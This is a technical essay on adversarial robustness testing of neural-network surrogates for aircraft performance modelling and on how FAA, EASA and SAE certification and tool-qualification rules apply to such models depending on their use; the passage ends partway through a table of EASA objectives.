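# Robustness testing of neural regressors for aircraft performance modelling, and what it means for certification

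## Neural regressors as aircraft performance models

An aircraft performance model is a function that takes flight conditions or design choices and returns a quantity engineers need, such as the angle of attack at a given speed and weight, the time to climb to cruising altitude, or the runway length needed for take-off. Engineers use these models throughout development, first to compare designs before anything flies and later to predict how a system will behave in conditions not yet flown. Traditionally, they build the models from physics by writing down the governing equations, supplying the aircraft's geometry and properties, calibrating against measurements and solving the equations numerically.

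Some engineers now train a neural network to do the same job. Such a network is a regressor, meaning that it predicts a continuous number, for example in degrees or kilograms, whereas a classifier picks a category. Most research on testing neural networks concerns classifiers, especially image classifiers, so anyone testing a performance model has to adapt methods designed for classifiers.

Speed is the most obvious reason to replace a physics simulation with a neural network. Engineers call the slow simulation that serves as their reference a high-fidelity model, and a fast model trained to imitate it a surrogate. In *SmOOD*, Ben Braiek, Tfaily and colleagues (2022) trained surrogates for three design quantities (maximum take-off weight, time to climb and runway length). The simulation took just under three hours, while the networks took between 1 and 16 milliseconds. Those times exclude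 the 6 to 23 hours of computing needed to choose each network's size and settings, and the more than two thousand simulation runs that supplied the training data. A surrogate therefore saves time when engineers reuse it over many design studies, as the engineers in that project expected to do.

Neural networks also require less knowledge of the system. Ben Braiek, Reid and Khomh (2022), in *Physics-Guided Adversarial Machine Learning for Aircraft Systems Simulation*, point out that a physics model often requires comprehensive information about the aircraft, as well as difficult calibration and validation. A network needs only recorded inputs and outputs, but an ordinary network has no constraint that keeps its predictions consistent with the physics its builders left out.

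### Flight tests and simulations as sources of data

Flight tests measure the real aircraft, but each data point is expensive to collect. It is usually a steady-state point, a stretch of flight in which speed, altitude and the other conditions stay steady long enough for the physical assumptions to apply. For some systems, a pilot must fly for tens of minutes to produce one. The two flight-test data sets that Ben Braiek and colleagues obtained from the manufacturer Bombardier contain 1,338 and 90 points. The sensors add noise, and the points cluster in conditions that are tested often.

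That leaves few test points in much of the flight envelope, the set of combinations of speed, altitude, temperature and configuration in which the aircraft may operate. Engineers have long managed with few points by using critical point analysis, in which they work out which conditions are hardest on a system, test those, and argue from their knowledge of the physics that the system will cope with the rest. A neural network fitted to the same few points has to interpolate between them, and no such argument supports its predictions there.

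With simulation, engineers can choose their training points. They commonly use Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of every input into the same number of levels and combines the levels at random, so that the sample covers each input evenly. But the sample can still miss most combinations of inputs. The surrogates in *SmOOD* have 15 design variables and 2,259 training points. Splitting each variable into a low half and a high half gives 32,768 combinations, so at least 93% of them contain no training point.

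Simulated data have no sensor noise, but a surrogate trained on them can only be as faithful to the aircraft as the simulation is. Measuring the surrogate's error against the simulation does not capture the simulation's own errors.

### Training and scoring a small network

These networks are small by current standards. A feedforward network passes its inputs through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and, in the usual design, sets negative results to zero. The last layer outputs the prediction. The angle-of-attack network of Ben Braiek and colleagues has three hidden layers of 128, 64 and 32 units, which gives it roughly 11,000 adjustable weights, or about eight for every flight-test point.

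Engineers first rescale the inputs and outputs so that quantities such as speed in knots and mass in tonnes have comparable spreads. A training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights step by step to reduce the mean squared error, the average squared difference between predicted and true values. It usually adds a penalty on large weights to discourage abrupt swings in the output between neighbouring points. Engineers keep some data out of training to score the result. When data are scarce, they split the data into ten portions, train ten times with a different portion left out each time, score each trained network on the portion left out, and average the ten scores.

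The usual score is the root mean square error, or RMSE:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the true value for the i-th held-out point, $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction and $n$ the number of points. The RMSE has the same unit as the output, so an angle-of-attack model has an RMSE in degrees. Dividing it by the range of the output gives a normalised RMSE, which can be compared across quantities with different units.

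A current example is CERASNet, a surrogate released in *ShapeBench* (Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues, 2026), an open benchmark for aerodynamic design. It approximates FAST-OAD, a program for the conceptual design of whole aircraft, for a reference airliner modelled on the Airbus A320. A four-layer network maps ten design variables, including wing aspect ratio, wing sweep, cruise altitude, number of engines and tail type, to six outputs. The team drew 3,000 designs by Latin hypercube sampling, of which FAST-OAD completed 2,981, and used a fifth of the data for validation. One evaluation takes about 533 microseconds with the network and 88 seconds with FAST-OAD.

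| CERASNet output | RMSE | Mean absolute error | Normalised RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum take-off weight | 220.9 kg | 170.1 kg | 0.70% |
| Operating empty weight | 130.3 kg | 101.4 kg | 0.58% |
| Fuel mass | 137.6 kg | 100.4 kg | 1.00% |
| Cruise fuel | 174.1 kg | 121.8 kg | 1.59% |

These are good scores for early design work. The percentages need careful reading because 220.9 kg is 0.70% of about 31.6 tonnes, less than half an A320's take-off weight. The divisor is presumably the spread of weights across the sampled designs. The reference is a conceptual design tool, which is much less realistic than a detailed airflow simulation, let alone a flight test.

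### Why a low average error is weak evidence about sparse regions

Suppose an angle-of-attack model is tested on 1,000 held-out points. It is wrong by 0.2 degrees on 980 of them and by 3 degrees on the other 20, which all come from heavy, slow flight with the flaps out. The RMSE is 0.47 degrees, which looks reasonable. If the held-out data contained no points from those conditions, the RMSE would be 0.2 degrees, even though the model would have the same fault.

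Training can also leave small subsets of the data badly fitted. As *SmOOD* explains, an algorithm that minimises average loss learns the patterns that hold for most of the data, and small subsets contribute little to that average. Held-out data from the same source as the training data do not correct for this, because they are sparse in the same places. The CERASNet scores give slight evidence of uneven error. For cruise fuel, the RMSE is 1.43 times the mean absolute error, compared with about 1.25 times for normally distributed errors, which suggests that a minority of designs have errors well above the typical one.

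Design optimisation makes matters worse, because an optimiser seeks the inputs with the best predicted performance, and these may lie where the surrogate overestimates performance. *ShapeBench* includes an example with NeuralFoil, a surrogate trained on tens of millions of runs of XFOIL, a program that computes the flow around wing sections. NeuralFoil's mean error in drag is as low as 0.37% in ordinary attached flow. Fazliani and colleagues used four optimisation methods to search for the section with the highest ratio of lift to drag. After refinement, the best designs had a ratio of about 360 according to NeuralFoil but about 327 according to XFOIL, which is about 9% lower. Part of the gap may come from dividing one predicted number by another, which magnifies errors, and part from designs at the edge of the region where NeuralFoil is reliable. However, on a second task, which averaged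 drag over six lift conditions, four of the five methods found designs on which the two programs agreed to within 0.5%.

An automated optimisation gives managers a single best configuration. Two senior Bombardier engineers interviewed for *SmOOD* warned that if 3 to 5% of the predictions behind it are unreliable, the chosen design's inefficiency might remain hidden for quite a while.

### Local robustness

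Average error concerns a whole data set. Local robustness concerns one input and its neighbourhood. In the form that Ben Braiek and colleagues give for regression, a model $f$ is locally robust at an input $x$ if

$$\text{for every } \hat{x}:\quad \|x-\hat{x}\|\le\delta \;\Rightarrow\; |f(x)-f(\hat{x})|\le\epsilon$$

For every input within distance delta of $x$, the model's output must differ from its output at $x$ by at most epsilon. For example, a model might predict an angle of attack of 5.0 degrees at some speed and weight, and an engineer might set delta at 1 knot of airspeed and epsilon at 0.5 degrees. If changing only the speed by 1 knot moves the prediction to 5.7 degrees, the model fails the test at that point, because 0.7 degrees is more than epsilon.

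A rough calculation supports the verdict. Lift grows with the square of speed, so at around 150 knots a 1-knot change alters the lift coefficient the wing needs by about 1.3%. For a typical wing at this angle, that is roughly a tenth of a degree, so a jump of 0.7 degrees comes from the network rather than the airflow.

Robustness is simpler to define for a classifier, because the label must stay the same. A picture of a runway with slightly altered pixels is still a picture of a runway. A regressor's output must be allowed to change, since the true angle of attack varies slightly with speed and only a constant function has an output that never changes. An engineer therefore has to choose a tolerance for that change. If it is too tight, the test flags correct physics and sensor noise as faults. An early version of the flight-test study had no tolerance and repeatedly reported many violations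 over slight deviations. If the tolerance is too loose, the test misses real jumps. The engineer must also choose how to measure the distance between inputs, since a knot of airspeed and a kilogram of weight have no common unit. In practice, experts set a separate bound for each input. A claim that a regressor "is robust" has no definite meaning until someone states delta, epsilon and the points at which the property holds.

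An adversarial test searches for counterexamples, which are inputs where the property fails. One counterexample proves that the property fails at that point, but a test that finds none may have missed one. Proving that none exist requires formal verification, a mathematical proof that covers every input in a stated region.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Accuracy is how close a model's output is to the true value, so checking it requires true values. Testing local robustness only involves comparing the model's outputs with each other, so the example above did not require knowing whether 5.0 or 5.7 degrees was correct. A model can therefore be perfectly robust and still useless, for example if it outputs 5 degrees for every input.

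Consistency with physics concerns the direction in which the output moves. Experts express it as sensitivity rules, which state how the output must change, or that it must stay constant, when given inputs change. For example, at constant weight a higher airspeed means a lower angle of attack, because a faster wing needs to deflect the air less. A model whose prediction rose by 0.05 degrees for every extra knot would pass the robustness test but have this relationship backwards. A model can also obey every sensitivity rule and still be inaccurate, for example if its predictions are always exactly 2 degrees too high.

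Engineers may even prefer a less accurate model if it is more consistent with physics. Ben Braiek and colleagues' collaborators at Bombardier held that a model with an average error of 1 degree and high consistency with physics across the flight envelope can be more useful than one with an error of 0.5 degrees and low consistency. This is the opinion of a few specialists about their own work, but it is reasonable, because engineers often use such a model to see how its output changes when a variable goes up or down, and an inconsistent model can get the direction of that change wrong.

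An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the training data, such as a combination of altitude and temperature that no test flight reached. Good results for the other three properties near the training points do not guarantee good results on such inputs. *SmOOD* uses the term differently, applying it to any input whose prediction error exceeds a margin derived from validation data, so an input in the middle of the training data can count as out-of-distribution if the model does badly on it. Aviation guidance uses the term operational design domain for the stated operating conditions in which a learned component is intended to work. This domain can be larger than the region the training data cover, and evidence is most needed and hardest to get in the part they do not cover.

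### Certifying an aircraft and qualifying a tool

Certification is an authority's finding that an aircraft design, including the equipment installed in the aircraft, meets the airworthiness rules. Ben Braiek and colleagues (2022) quote the American rules for large aeroplanes as requiring that equipment and systems "perform their intended functions under all foreseeable operating conditions". A surrogate running on a design office computer is not equipment in this sense, and no authority certifies it.

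Qualification applies to the tools and models engineers use during development. Tool qualification provides evidence that engineers can rely on a development or verification tool when nobody independently checks its output. For a simulation model, the evidence must show that it reproduces the real system's behaviour over the conditions in which engineers will use it. Whether anyone asks for such evidence depends on how the output is used. If engineers use a surrogate to narrow down wing shapes and then rerun the chosen design through the high-fidelity model, a bad prediction wastes time and money. If they offer the predictions to the authority in place of a flight test, the model becomes part of a means of compliance, a method the authority accepts for showing that a rule is met, and its errors can affect safety. A network that runs on board and feeds a display or a control system is itself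 subject to certification. The same network of 11,000 weights could be used in any of these ways, and the approval rules differ for each.

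## Which approval rules apply, by use of the model

Aviation authorities approve aircraft designs, training devices and operators' procedures, but they have no separate approval for a mathematical model. Most of the rules come from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

### Early design optimisation

No airworthiness rule applies to the surrogate at this stage. The authority examines the design that the manufacturer eventually submits, and the manufacturer must prove that the design complies, regardless of how it was developed. The manufacturer decides how much robustness testing to do.

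Engineers can easily leave this category without noticing. Suppose they use a surrogate to predict the loads in 5,000 flight conditions, pick the 50 worst, and run only those through the high-fidelity model for a compliance report. Every number in the report comes from the high-fidelity model, but the choice of the 50 conditions depends on the surrogate. If the network badly underestimates the load in one of the other 4,950, the report won't reveal the error. Adversarial testing for such underestimates then matters for safety, even though the authority never sees a surrogate prediction.

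### Predictions offered as proof of compliance

To obtain a type certificate, a manufacturer has to show that its design meets every applicable paragraph of the airworthiness code. For large aeroplanes, the codes are Part 25 of Title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations and EASA's CS-25. According to an EASA (2026) presentation on certification, the manufacturer proposes a means of compliance and the authority decides whether to accept it. This procedure does not rule out neural networks in advance, but the manufacturer has to justify using one.

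The main requirement for flight characteristics and performance is § 25.21 of the US *Part 25—Airworthiness Standards* (first issued in 1964; eCFR text as of June 2026). The manufacturer must use tests on an aeroplane of the type, or "calculations based on, and equal in accuracy to, the results of testing". A network trained on flight-test points is arguably based on test results. A surrogate trained on simulation is less directly based on them, because someone must first validate the simulation against the tests.

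Equal accuracy is the harder condition. Robustness testing cannot establish it, because the test compares the model's predictions only with each other, but a failed test can refute it. In the earlier example, one extra knot of airspeed moved the predicted angle of attack by 0.7 degrees, when a change of only about 0.1 is physically possible. The errors at the two points must therefore differ by about 0.6 degrees or more. An engineer can conclude from this, without a new flight test, that at least one of the predictions is wrong by about 0.3 degrees or more.

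The same paragraph requires the manufacturer to systematically investigate each probable combination of weight and centre of gravity, unless it can reasonably infer compliance from the combinations already investigated. A network provides no physical basis for inferring compliance between test points, so tests of local robustness and of sensitivity rules are relevant evidence, although § 25.21 mentions neither.

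Some performance rules already require a form of robustness, but from the aeroplane rather than a model. Under § 25.107, the manufacturer must show that, with one engine failed, starting to raise the nose 5 knots below the established speed does not lengthen the take-off distance. Reasonably expected variations from the take-off procedure may not cause "marked increases" in the published distances either. An engineer could test a learned model of take-off distance against both conditions, and the rule already fixes the size of the first change.

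Engineers writing about learned models more often quote another paragraph, § 25.1309, whose wording has changed. The FAA's *§ 25.1309 Equipment, systems, and installations* (2013) reproduces the old text, which required equipment to perform its intended functions "under any foreseeable operating condition". The FAA's copy of *JAR 25.1309 Equipment, systems and installations* (2022) shows almost the same phrase in the older European code. Ben Braiek and colleagues accordingly limited their search for counterexamples to foreseeable conditions. The FAA's final rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024) removed the phrase from the American text when it took effect on 26 September 2024. Equipment and systems must now "perform as intended under the airplane operating and environmental conditions", and CS-25 has equivalent wording.

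The new text arguably suits learned components better, because it refers to the conditions in which this aeroplane operates, and these are easier to turn into an operational design domain than all the conditions an engineer might foresee. The paragraph applies only to systems on which compliance with the performance requirements depends, not to the requirements themselves. A prediction of take-off distance in a compliance report therefore falls under § 25.21, while a model of how well an ice protection system works is relevant to § 25.1309.

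Certification by analysis is the wider aim of replacing some tests with virtual assessments. Part 25 already permits this in places. For example, manufacturers may derive the minimum speed for lifting off the runway from free-air data, provided ground take-off tests verify the data. But it is not yet a general method. In June 2026, Aviation Week's *DLR Sees Certification By Analysis Helping To Mature Technology Sooner* described it as a long-pursued idea that had yet to materialise.

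Guidance on when to trust a simulation for certification is recent. The standards body SAE International published ARP7094, *Recommended Practice for Using Modeling and Simulation for Certification of Aircraft*, in February 2025. It is written for advanced air mobility (new types of aircraft such as electric air taxis), but manufacturers may use it for other aircraft. It does not cover structural design, and its scope statement does not mention learned models.

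For helicopters, the *Preliminary Guidelines for the Rotorcraft Certification by Simulation Process* (2023) set out a process that starts from the certification paragraph and relies on judgements of influence, predictability and credibility. Roughly, influence is how much of the compliance case rests on the simulation, predictability is how far the simulation must predict beyond tested conditions, and credibility is how well founded trust in it is. A network trained on clustered flight-test points would probably do worst on predictability.

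### Flight training simulators

Airlines train pilots in simulators that the aviation authority has qualified. The American rules are in the eCFR's *Part 60—Flight Simulation Training Device Initial and Continuing Qualification and Use* (2006, text as of July 2026), and EASA's counterpart, CS-FSTD, follows the same principle. The organisation responsible for the simulator gives the FAA validation data, which must include the manufacturer's flight-test data. It then runs a prescribed set of manoeuvres on the simulator and shows that each result matches the validation data within a stated tolerance. The tests and tolerances are listed in a table of about fifty pages in the FAA's *14CFR60 Searchable Version*. Pilots who know the aircraft also fly the simulator and judge whether it behaves correctly.

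This arrangement suits a neural network better than the other approval routes do. The simulator is tested as a black box, so it makes little difference whether its aerodynamic model consists of equations, tables or weights. The tolerances apply to individual results, so a good average does not compensate for a bad result.

Part 60 also prohibits overfitting, though not by that term: a simulator must not be programmed so that its mathematical model is correct only at the validation points. A flexible network fitted to a few flight-test points can easily have this fault, and the tolerance tests cannot reveal it because they are run at those same points. Adversarial tests around and between the points would check for it directly, but Part 60 does not prescribe them. In practice, detection therefore depends on the pilots' evaluation, which covers only a sample of conditions.

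An engineer might instead want to use a network's predictions as the reference data. Part 60 allows validation data from an engineering simulation if the FAA accepts them, but on strict terms:

- The original simulation must have full validation from flight tests.
- The data may cover only incremental changes to the aircraft.
- The predictions must follow from accepted aeronautical principles with a record of success.
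- The supplier must document the mathematical model well enough for others to reproduce its results, generally within 40% of the tolerance that applies to flight-test data.

A network easily meets the last condition, since anyone with the weights can recompute its output. The third condition is the obstacle, because an ordinary network is not based on aeronautical principles. Test results showing that the network obeys sensitivity rules might help an applicant argue that it meets this condition, but the FAA would have to accept the argument.

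Retraining the network modifies the simulator, so the operator must complete all the applicable tests again before using it, and must record each change to the aerodynamic model with the reason for it. A change to one entry in an aerodynamic table affects nearby conditions, but retraining can alter the network's output anywhere. The operator would therefore find it hard to argue that any test of a quantity the network affects is inapplicable.

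### Take-off and landing calculations on the ground or on a tablet

Before each flight, the crew or a dispatcher calculates the take-off speeds and checks whether the runway is long enough. The numbers come from type certification. Under § 25.105, the manufacturer must determine the take-off speeds, distances and flight paths at each weight, altitude and temperature within the aircraft's operating limits, and publishes the results in the approved flight manual. The software on a pilot's tablet, known as an electronic flight bag, reproduces those results for the runway and weather of the day.

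The tablet is not installed equipment, so its software does not go through aircraft certification. The airline needs authorisation under the operating rules and has to show that the application's results agree with the approved data. A neural network used this way would be a surrogate for the flight manual.

Unlike the flight-test models, such a surrogate has a reference answer throughout its domain. A grid of 100 weights, 50 altitudes, 50 temperatures, 40 winds and 10 runway slopes has 100 million combinations. Fazliani and colleagues measured 533 microseconds per evaluation for their surrogate. At that speed, a single computer would calculate the network's outputs for comparison with the reference answers in just under 15 hours. Few other uses of a performance model permit such a thorough check. Robustness evidence is then needed mainly between the grid points, where a bound on how fast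 the output can change would rule out a hidden spike.

The test must also distinguish overestimates from underestimates. A predicted take-off distance that is 50 metres too long may force the airline to carry less payload, while one that is 50 metres too short reduces the safety margin. Part 25 already requires conservative corrections for wind. Take-off data may count at most half of a headwind and must count at least one and a half times a tailwind, so a 10-knot headwind counts as at most 5 knots and a 10-knot tailwind as at least 15. RMSE and the usual definition of local robustness treat overestimates and underestimates alike, so an engineer would need a separate, tighter limit on predictions that are too short.

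Another hazard is a wrong entry. If a pilot types 62 tonnes instead of 72, both values may be valid inputs, and even an accurate application will return the wrong speeds. Testing the network cannot detect this error, so operators rely on cross-checks between crew members.

### Software installed in the aircraft

The requirements are most detailed when the network runs on board, for instance to estimate angle of attack for a stall warning. Two documents cover most of the development work. Under the first, ARP4754B, SAE's guideline for developing aircraft and systems, engineers first assign each function a level based on the consequences of its failure, from A, where failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. The level determines how rigorous the development must be. SAE's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (June 2026) offers recommendations on areas of the guideline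 that may need explaining before companies can apply them.

The second document, DO-178C, applies to the software. Both authorities accept it as a means of compliance. Under it, engineers write high-level requirements, refine them into low-level ones, write code that implements these, and test the code against both sets.

DO-178C also defines robustness in its own way, as the extent to which software continues to operate correctly despite abnormal inputs and conditions. A tester might feed the angle-of-attack function a negative airspeed, an airspeed of 900 knots, a frozen sensor value or no data. The tester then checks that the function responds as the requirements state, for example by flagging its output as invalid.

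Machine learning researchers use "robustness" for a different test, in which normal inputs are changed slightly. Passing one kind of test is little evidence of passing the other. With a few lines of conventional code that reject any airspeed outside the valid range, the software would pass the DO-178C tests, whatever the network does. Its output could still jump by 0.7 degrees when the airspeed rises from 150 to 151 knots. A certification report that claims the software "passed robustness testing" therefore needs to specify which kind.

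DO-178C also requires tests with normal inputs. Testers divide these inputs into classes that the software should treat alike and try representatives of each class. In conventional code, the requirements and the branches in the program justify the classes. Nothing comparable justifies them in a neural network, but a proof of local robustness could help by showing that a tested input is representative of those near it.

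Two other parts of DO-178C fit a trained network badly. One is traceability, the practice of linking every piece of code to the requirement it implements. Engineers can trace the code that multiplies inputs by weights to a requirement for that multiplication, but they cannot trace the weights themselves. In the angle-of-attack network, for example, none of the roughly 11,000 weights corresponds to a statement such as "a higher airspeed at constant weight gives a lower angle of attack".

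The other is structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests exercise. At level C the tests must execute every statement, and at levels B and A they must also exercise the decisions in the code, with more detail required at level A. Code that no test reaches may contain an unintended function. For a neural network this measure has almost no value, because every input passes through every layer. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can achieve 100% coverage. That test would achieve the same coverage with random numbers in place of the trained weights, because the weights are data and the code is a short loop of multiplications and additions.

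SAE documented these problems in 2021 in AIR6988, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, which reviewed whether existing software, hardware and system standards are compatible with typical machine learning development. According to a summary by Bezzecchi and colleagues at Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, the report concluded that the traditional methods are not sufficient on their own. The concerns they list from it include the use of data in place of explicit requirements, unintended behaviour caused by gaps in training data, and the difficulty of finding that behaviour with conventional tests. The report also set out what a new standard would need, and a joint committee has since been drafting one, ED-324/ARP6983.

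AIR6988 identifies a mismatch between methods but does not conclude that networks cannot be certified. The FAA has already agreed to a means of compliance for a small Collins network that recommends cruise altitudes to pilots, a level D function. Engineers can also partly remedy the traceability problem by writing requirements for the network's behaviour and testing those, although they cannot write a requirement for each weight. Ben Braiek and colleagues' sensitivity rules are requirements of this kind.

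Part 25's rules for airspeed indicators provide a precedent for limiting the largest error and requiring sensitivity across whole speed ranges. Under § 25.1323, the error of the installed system may not exceed 3% or 5 knots, whichever is greater, anywhere in a stated speed range. Near the stall and above the maximum operating speed, the indicated airspeed must change perceptibly with the actual airspeed "and in the same sense". The paragraph on angle-of-attack sensors, § 25.1324, covers only protection against rain and ice, so engineers who install a learned angle-of-attack estimate would have to propose similar limits themselves.

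### When a tool needs qualification

Under DO-178C, a software tool used to produce or check airborne software needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output as the standard prescribes. A companion document, DO-330, explains how to qualify the tool at one of five levels, of which level 1 is the strictest. At level 5, engineers mainly have to define what the tool must do in their project and show that it does so. At level 1, they must develop the tool almost as rigorously as level A airborne software.

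| Role of the tool | Example involving a neural network | Tool level for software at A / B / C / D |
|---|---|---|
| Its output becomes part of the airborne software | A surrogate fills in a look-up table for a flight computer | 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 |
| It automates a check, and engineers drop other work on the strength of the result | A program proves local robustness, and engineers cancel other tests | 4 / 4 / 5 / 5 |
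| It automates a check and could miss an error | A surrogate supplies the expected results for software tests | 5 / 5 / 5 / 5 |

The second row applies to robustness testing itself. A program that runs adversarial tests needs no qualification if engineers still do everything else DO-178C requires, because it replaces none of that work. They have to qualify the program if they want to do less of that work because it found no counterexamples.

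DO-330 applies only when another standard or an authority calls for tool qualification. A surrogate in a design office usually falls outside DO-178C, because it neither produces nor checks airborne software. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) proposed a broader principle for AI-based tools in any organisation that an authority has approved, which would include aircraft manufacturers. Under this principle, tools whose outputs are "fully and independently verified" may not need qualification. If people rely on an output in a safety-related activity without such verification, EASA says they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

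The paper states EASA's position for discussion and is not a rule. That position would not affect most design work with surrogates. Engineers who rerun the chosen wing through an independent high-fidelity model have verified the only prediction on which the certified design depends. In the example with 5,000 load conditions, they have verified 50 outputs but relied on the other 4,950, unverified, to decide which conditions to leave out. On a plain reading of "fully", that surrogate would be a candidate for qualification. EASA lists robustness testing among the evidence for AI-based systems in general, but the paper does not specify what evidence would be needed to qualify a tool.

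### One angle-of-attack model in three uses

Suppose a manufacturer has trained an angle-of-attack network on steady-state flight-test points. Its average absolute error is 1 degree, and it obeys the sensitivity rules almost everywhere. The manufacturer's second network has an average error of 0.5 degrees but often breaks the rules. Bombardier's specialists compared these two kinds of model and said they could prefer the first.

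In a trade study, engineers compare the angle of attack at two candidate approach speeds, and no certification authority is involved. An error common to both predictions cancels out, so the direction and size of the change matter more than the absolute value. The first network is the better choice here, and tests of sensitivity rules are the most useful evidence for it.

The manufacturer then wants certification at a higher weight and offers the network's predictions in place of some test flights. § 25.21 now applies, and the absolute error matters. Suppose the wing has a lift coefficient of 1.5 that rises by 0.1 per degree of angle of attack. An error of 1 degree is then roughly a 7% error in lift, or 3.3% in speed. For most twin-engine jets, Part 25 requires the take-off safety speed to be at least 13% above the reference stall speed, so the error would use up about a quarter of that margin.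 The authority would have good reason to reject the first network. The second has half the error on average, but it breaks some of the rules, which suggests larger errors at untested weights. Neither network has data above the heaviest weight flown, where the manufacturer most needs the prediction, so the manufacturer would still have to fly at least some of those points.

Finally, suppose a simulator company wants the network for a training device, and the tolerance for angle of attack is 1.5 degrees. If the errors are roughly normally distributed, the first network would miss the tolerance in nearly one comparison in four, and the second in fewer than one in fifty. The first network, which engineers preferred for the trade study, would fail. The second would pass unless someone checked its behaviour between the validation points. Both networks were trained only on steady-state points, but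 most tests in Part 60 call for a time history of a manoeuvre. Tolerance tests on steady flight would not reveal this limitation.

Under SAE International's ARP7094, a manufacturer that offers a qualified training simulator as evidence for aircraft certification has to substantiate the simulator's models separately for that purpose.

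## What aviation guidance on machine learning asks of robustness evidence

The approval rules described so far apply to all kinds of models. EASA has been writing guidance specifically for machine learning since 2021, and SAE International is drafting an industry standard with EUROCAE, which develops aviation standards in Europe. None of this was binding in autumn 2026, but it is the best available indication of what an authority will want from the developer of a neural regressor.

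### Legal standing and status in late 2026

The most detailed document is Issue 02 of EASA's Concept Paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, from March 2024. It lists numbered objectives for the applicant (the company seeking approval), many with an "anticipated" means of compliance. EASA presents these as a first usable set rather than definitive guidance, and warns that following them does not guarantee approval. EASA may still refer to them in a Certification Review Item, a document in which the agency and an applicant settle a question specific to a project.

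EASA is now turning the guidance into rules. Its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, make Issue 02 the basis for this work. The first draft for public comment, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, came out on 10 November 2025. It sets general requirements for systems that assist people or work with them. It covers supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not responded to them by 10 September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal, planned for 2026, will adapt the general requirements to individual domains such as airworthiness. That proposal matters more to an aircraft manufacturer, but EASA had not published it by 10 September either.

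NPA 2025-07 is also EASA's response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply to aircraft only indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation law so that the Commission must take them into account when it writes aviation rules. One of these requirements, Article 15, covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and lists adversarial examples among the attacks that developers must guard against where appropriate. The Act treats adversarial examples as a security problem, in which someone manipulates the input on purpose. Engineers testing a performance model use the same kind of search as an attacker, but to find ordinary flight conditions in which the model fails.

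On 3 June 2026 EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, with comments due by 12 August. EASA (2026) announced additions on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), symbolic AI (systems built on explicit logic) and advanced automation, in which the human is remote or absent. None of these concerns a supervised regressor that gives a pilot a number, and EASA announced no change to the objectives on stability, robustness or generalisation. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026), a personal essay on the new issue, still explains EASA's approach through learning assurance and the W-shaped process, so both presumably remain.

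The industry standard is numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. Unmanned Airspace's *EUROCAE, SAE finalize draft standards for AI-based aeronautical products’ development and certification* reported that the committee completed its seventh draft in 2025, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on it from 1 August to mid-September. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) told an FAA meeting in August 2025 that they aimed to publish in June 2026, but in October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027, so developers may have to apply the standard for some months without official examples. Even after publication, following the standard will not count as an accepted means of compliance until an authority recognises it.

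The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets out principles rather than objectives that an applicant could test a model against. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes both the FAA and EASA as still developing their guidance. For now, a US applicant has to agree with the FAA on a means of compliance for each project, as Collins Aerospace did for its cruise-altitude network.

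### The W-shaped process

EASA calls its approach learning assurance. It covers the planned work that shows, "at an adequate level of confidence", that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process, and that the result has "sufficient generalisation and robustness capabilities". EASA does not quantify "adequate" or "sufficient".

The objectives apply to what EASA calls an AI/ML constituent, which is the model together with the conventional code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. For the angle-of-attack network, that includes the code that rescales airspeed and weight and rejects implausible airspeeds, such as 900 knots. A developer can therefore compensate for some of the network's weaknesses in the conventional code, for example by limiting how fast the output may change.

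Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. They refine requirements on the way down, and on the way up they test the product against them. A learned model goes through this twice, first as a trained model on a workstation and then as the version that runs on the aircraft's computer, and the two Vs side by side make a W. The diagram in EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* shows the W running alongside the ordinary V for the system's conventional parts and the safety assessment. For the angle-of-attack network, the steps would be roughly these:

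1. Engineers write a plan for learning assurance and set requirements for the constituent, including its operating conditions, its permitted error and the quality of its data. Specialists review them.
2. They collect flight-test points, clean them and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. They choose the type of network and the training algorithm, and set the measures by which they will judge the trained model.
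4. They train the network and use the validation set to choose between versions.
5. They verify the trained network with the test set, including its stability and robustness. This completes the first V.
6. They convert the network into a form that the aircraft's computer can run.
7. They repeat the main checks on the converted network and integrate it with the rest of the constituent.
8. They check independently that the data and learning steps were sound, and verify the constituent against the requirements from step 1.

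Step 7 is necessary because conversion can change the model's behaviour. If the converted network stores its output in 8 bits over a range of 40 degrees, the output can take only 256 values, about 0.16 degrees apart. One extra knot of airspeed should change the angle of attack by about 0.1 degrees, so the converted network's output would sometimes not change and sometimes change too much, even if the original network was smooth.

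Developers also discover new requirements during development. If the network is unreliable above 70 tonnes, they may restrict it to lower weights. Under objectives DA-08 and DA-09, they must validate that requirement and pass it to the engineers doing the safety assessment, who must then decide what the aircraft will use for angle of attack above that weight.

### The objectives that concern robustness

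The table lists the main objectives in Issue 02 that relate to robustness, with evidence that the developer of an angle-of-attack regressor might supply. EASA gives no such example, so the last column is an interpretation.

| Objective | What the applicant has to do | Possible evidence for the regressor |
|---|---|---|
| DA-02 | Set requirements for the constituent, including monitoring of its operating conditions and detection of OOD inputs | A specification of the monitor and its permitted error rates |
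| DA-03 | Define the parameters of the operational design domain (ODD) | Ranges of speed, weight, altitude and flap setting, and how they depend on each other |
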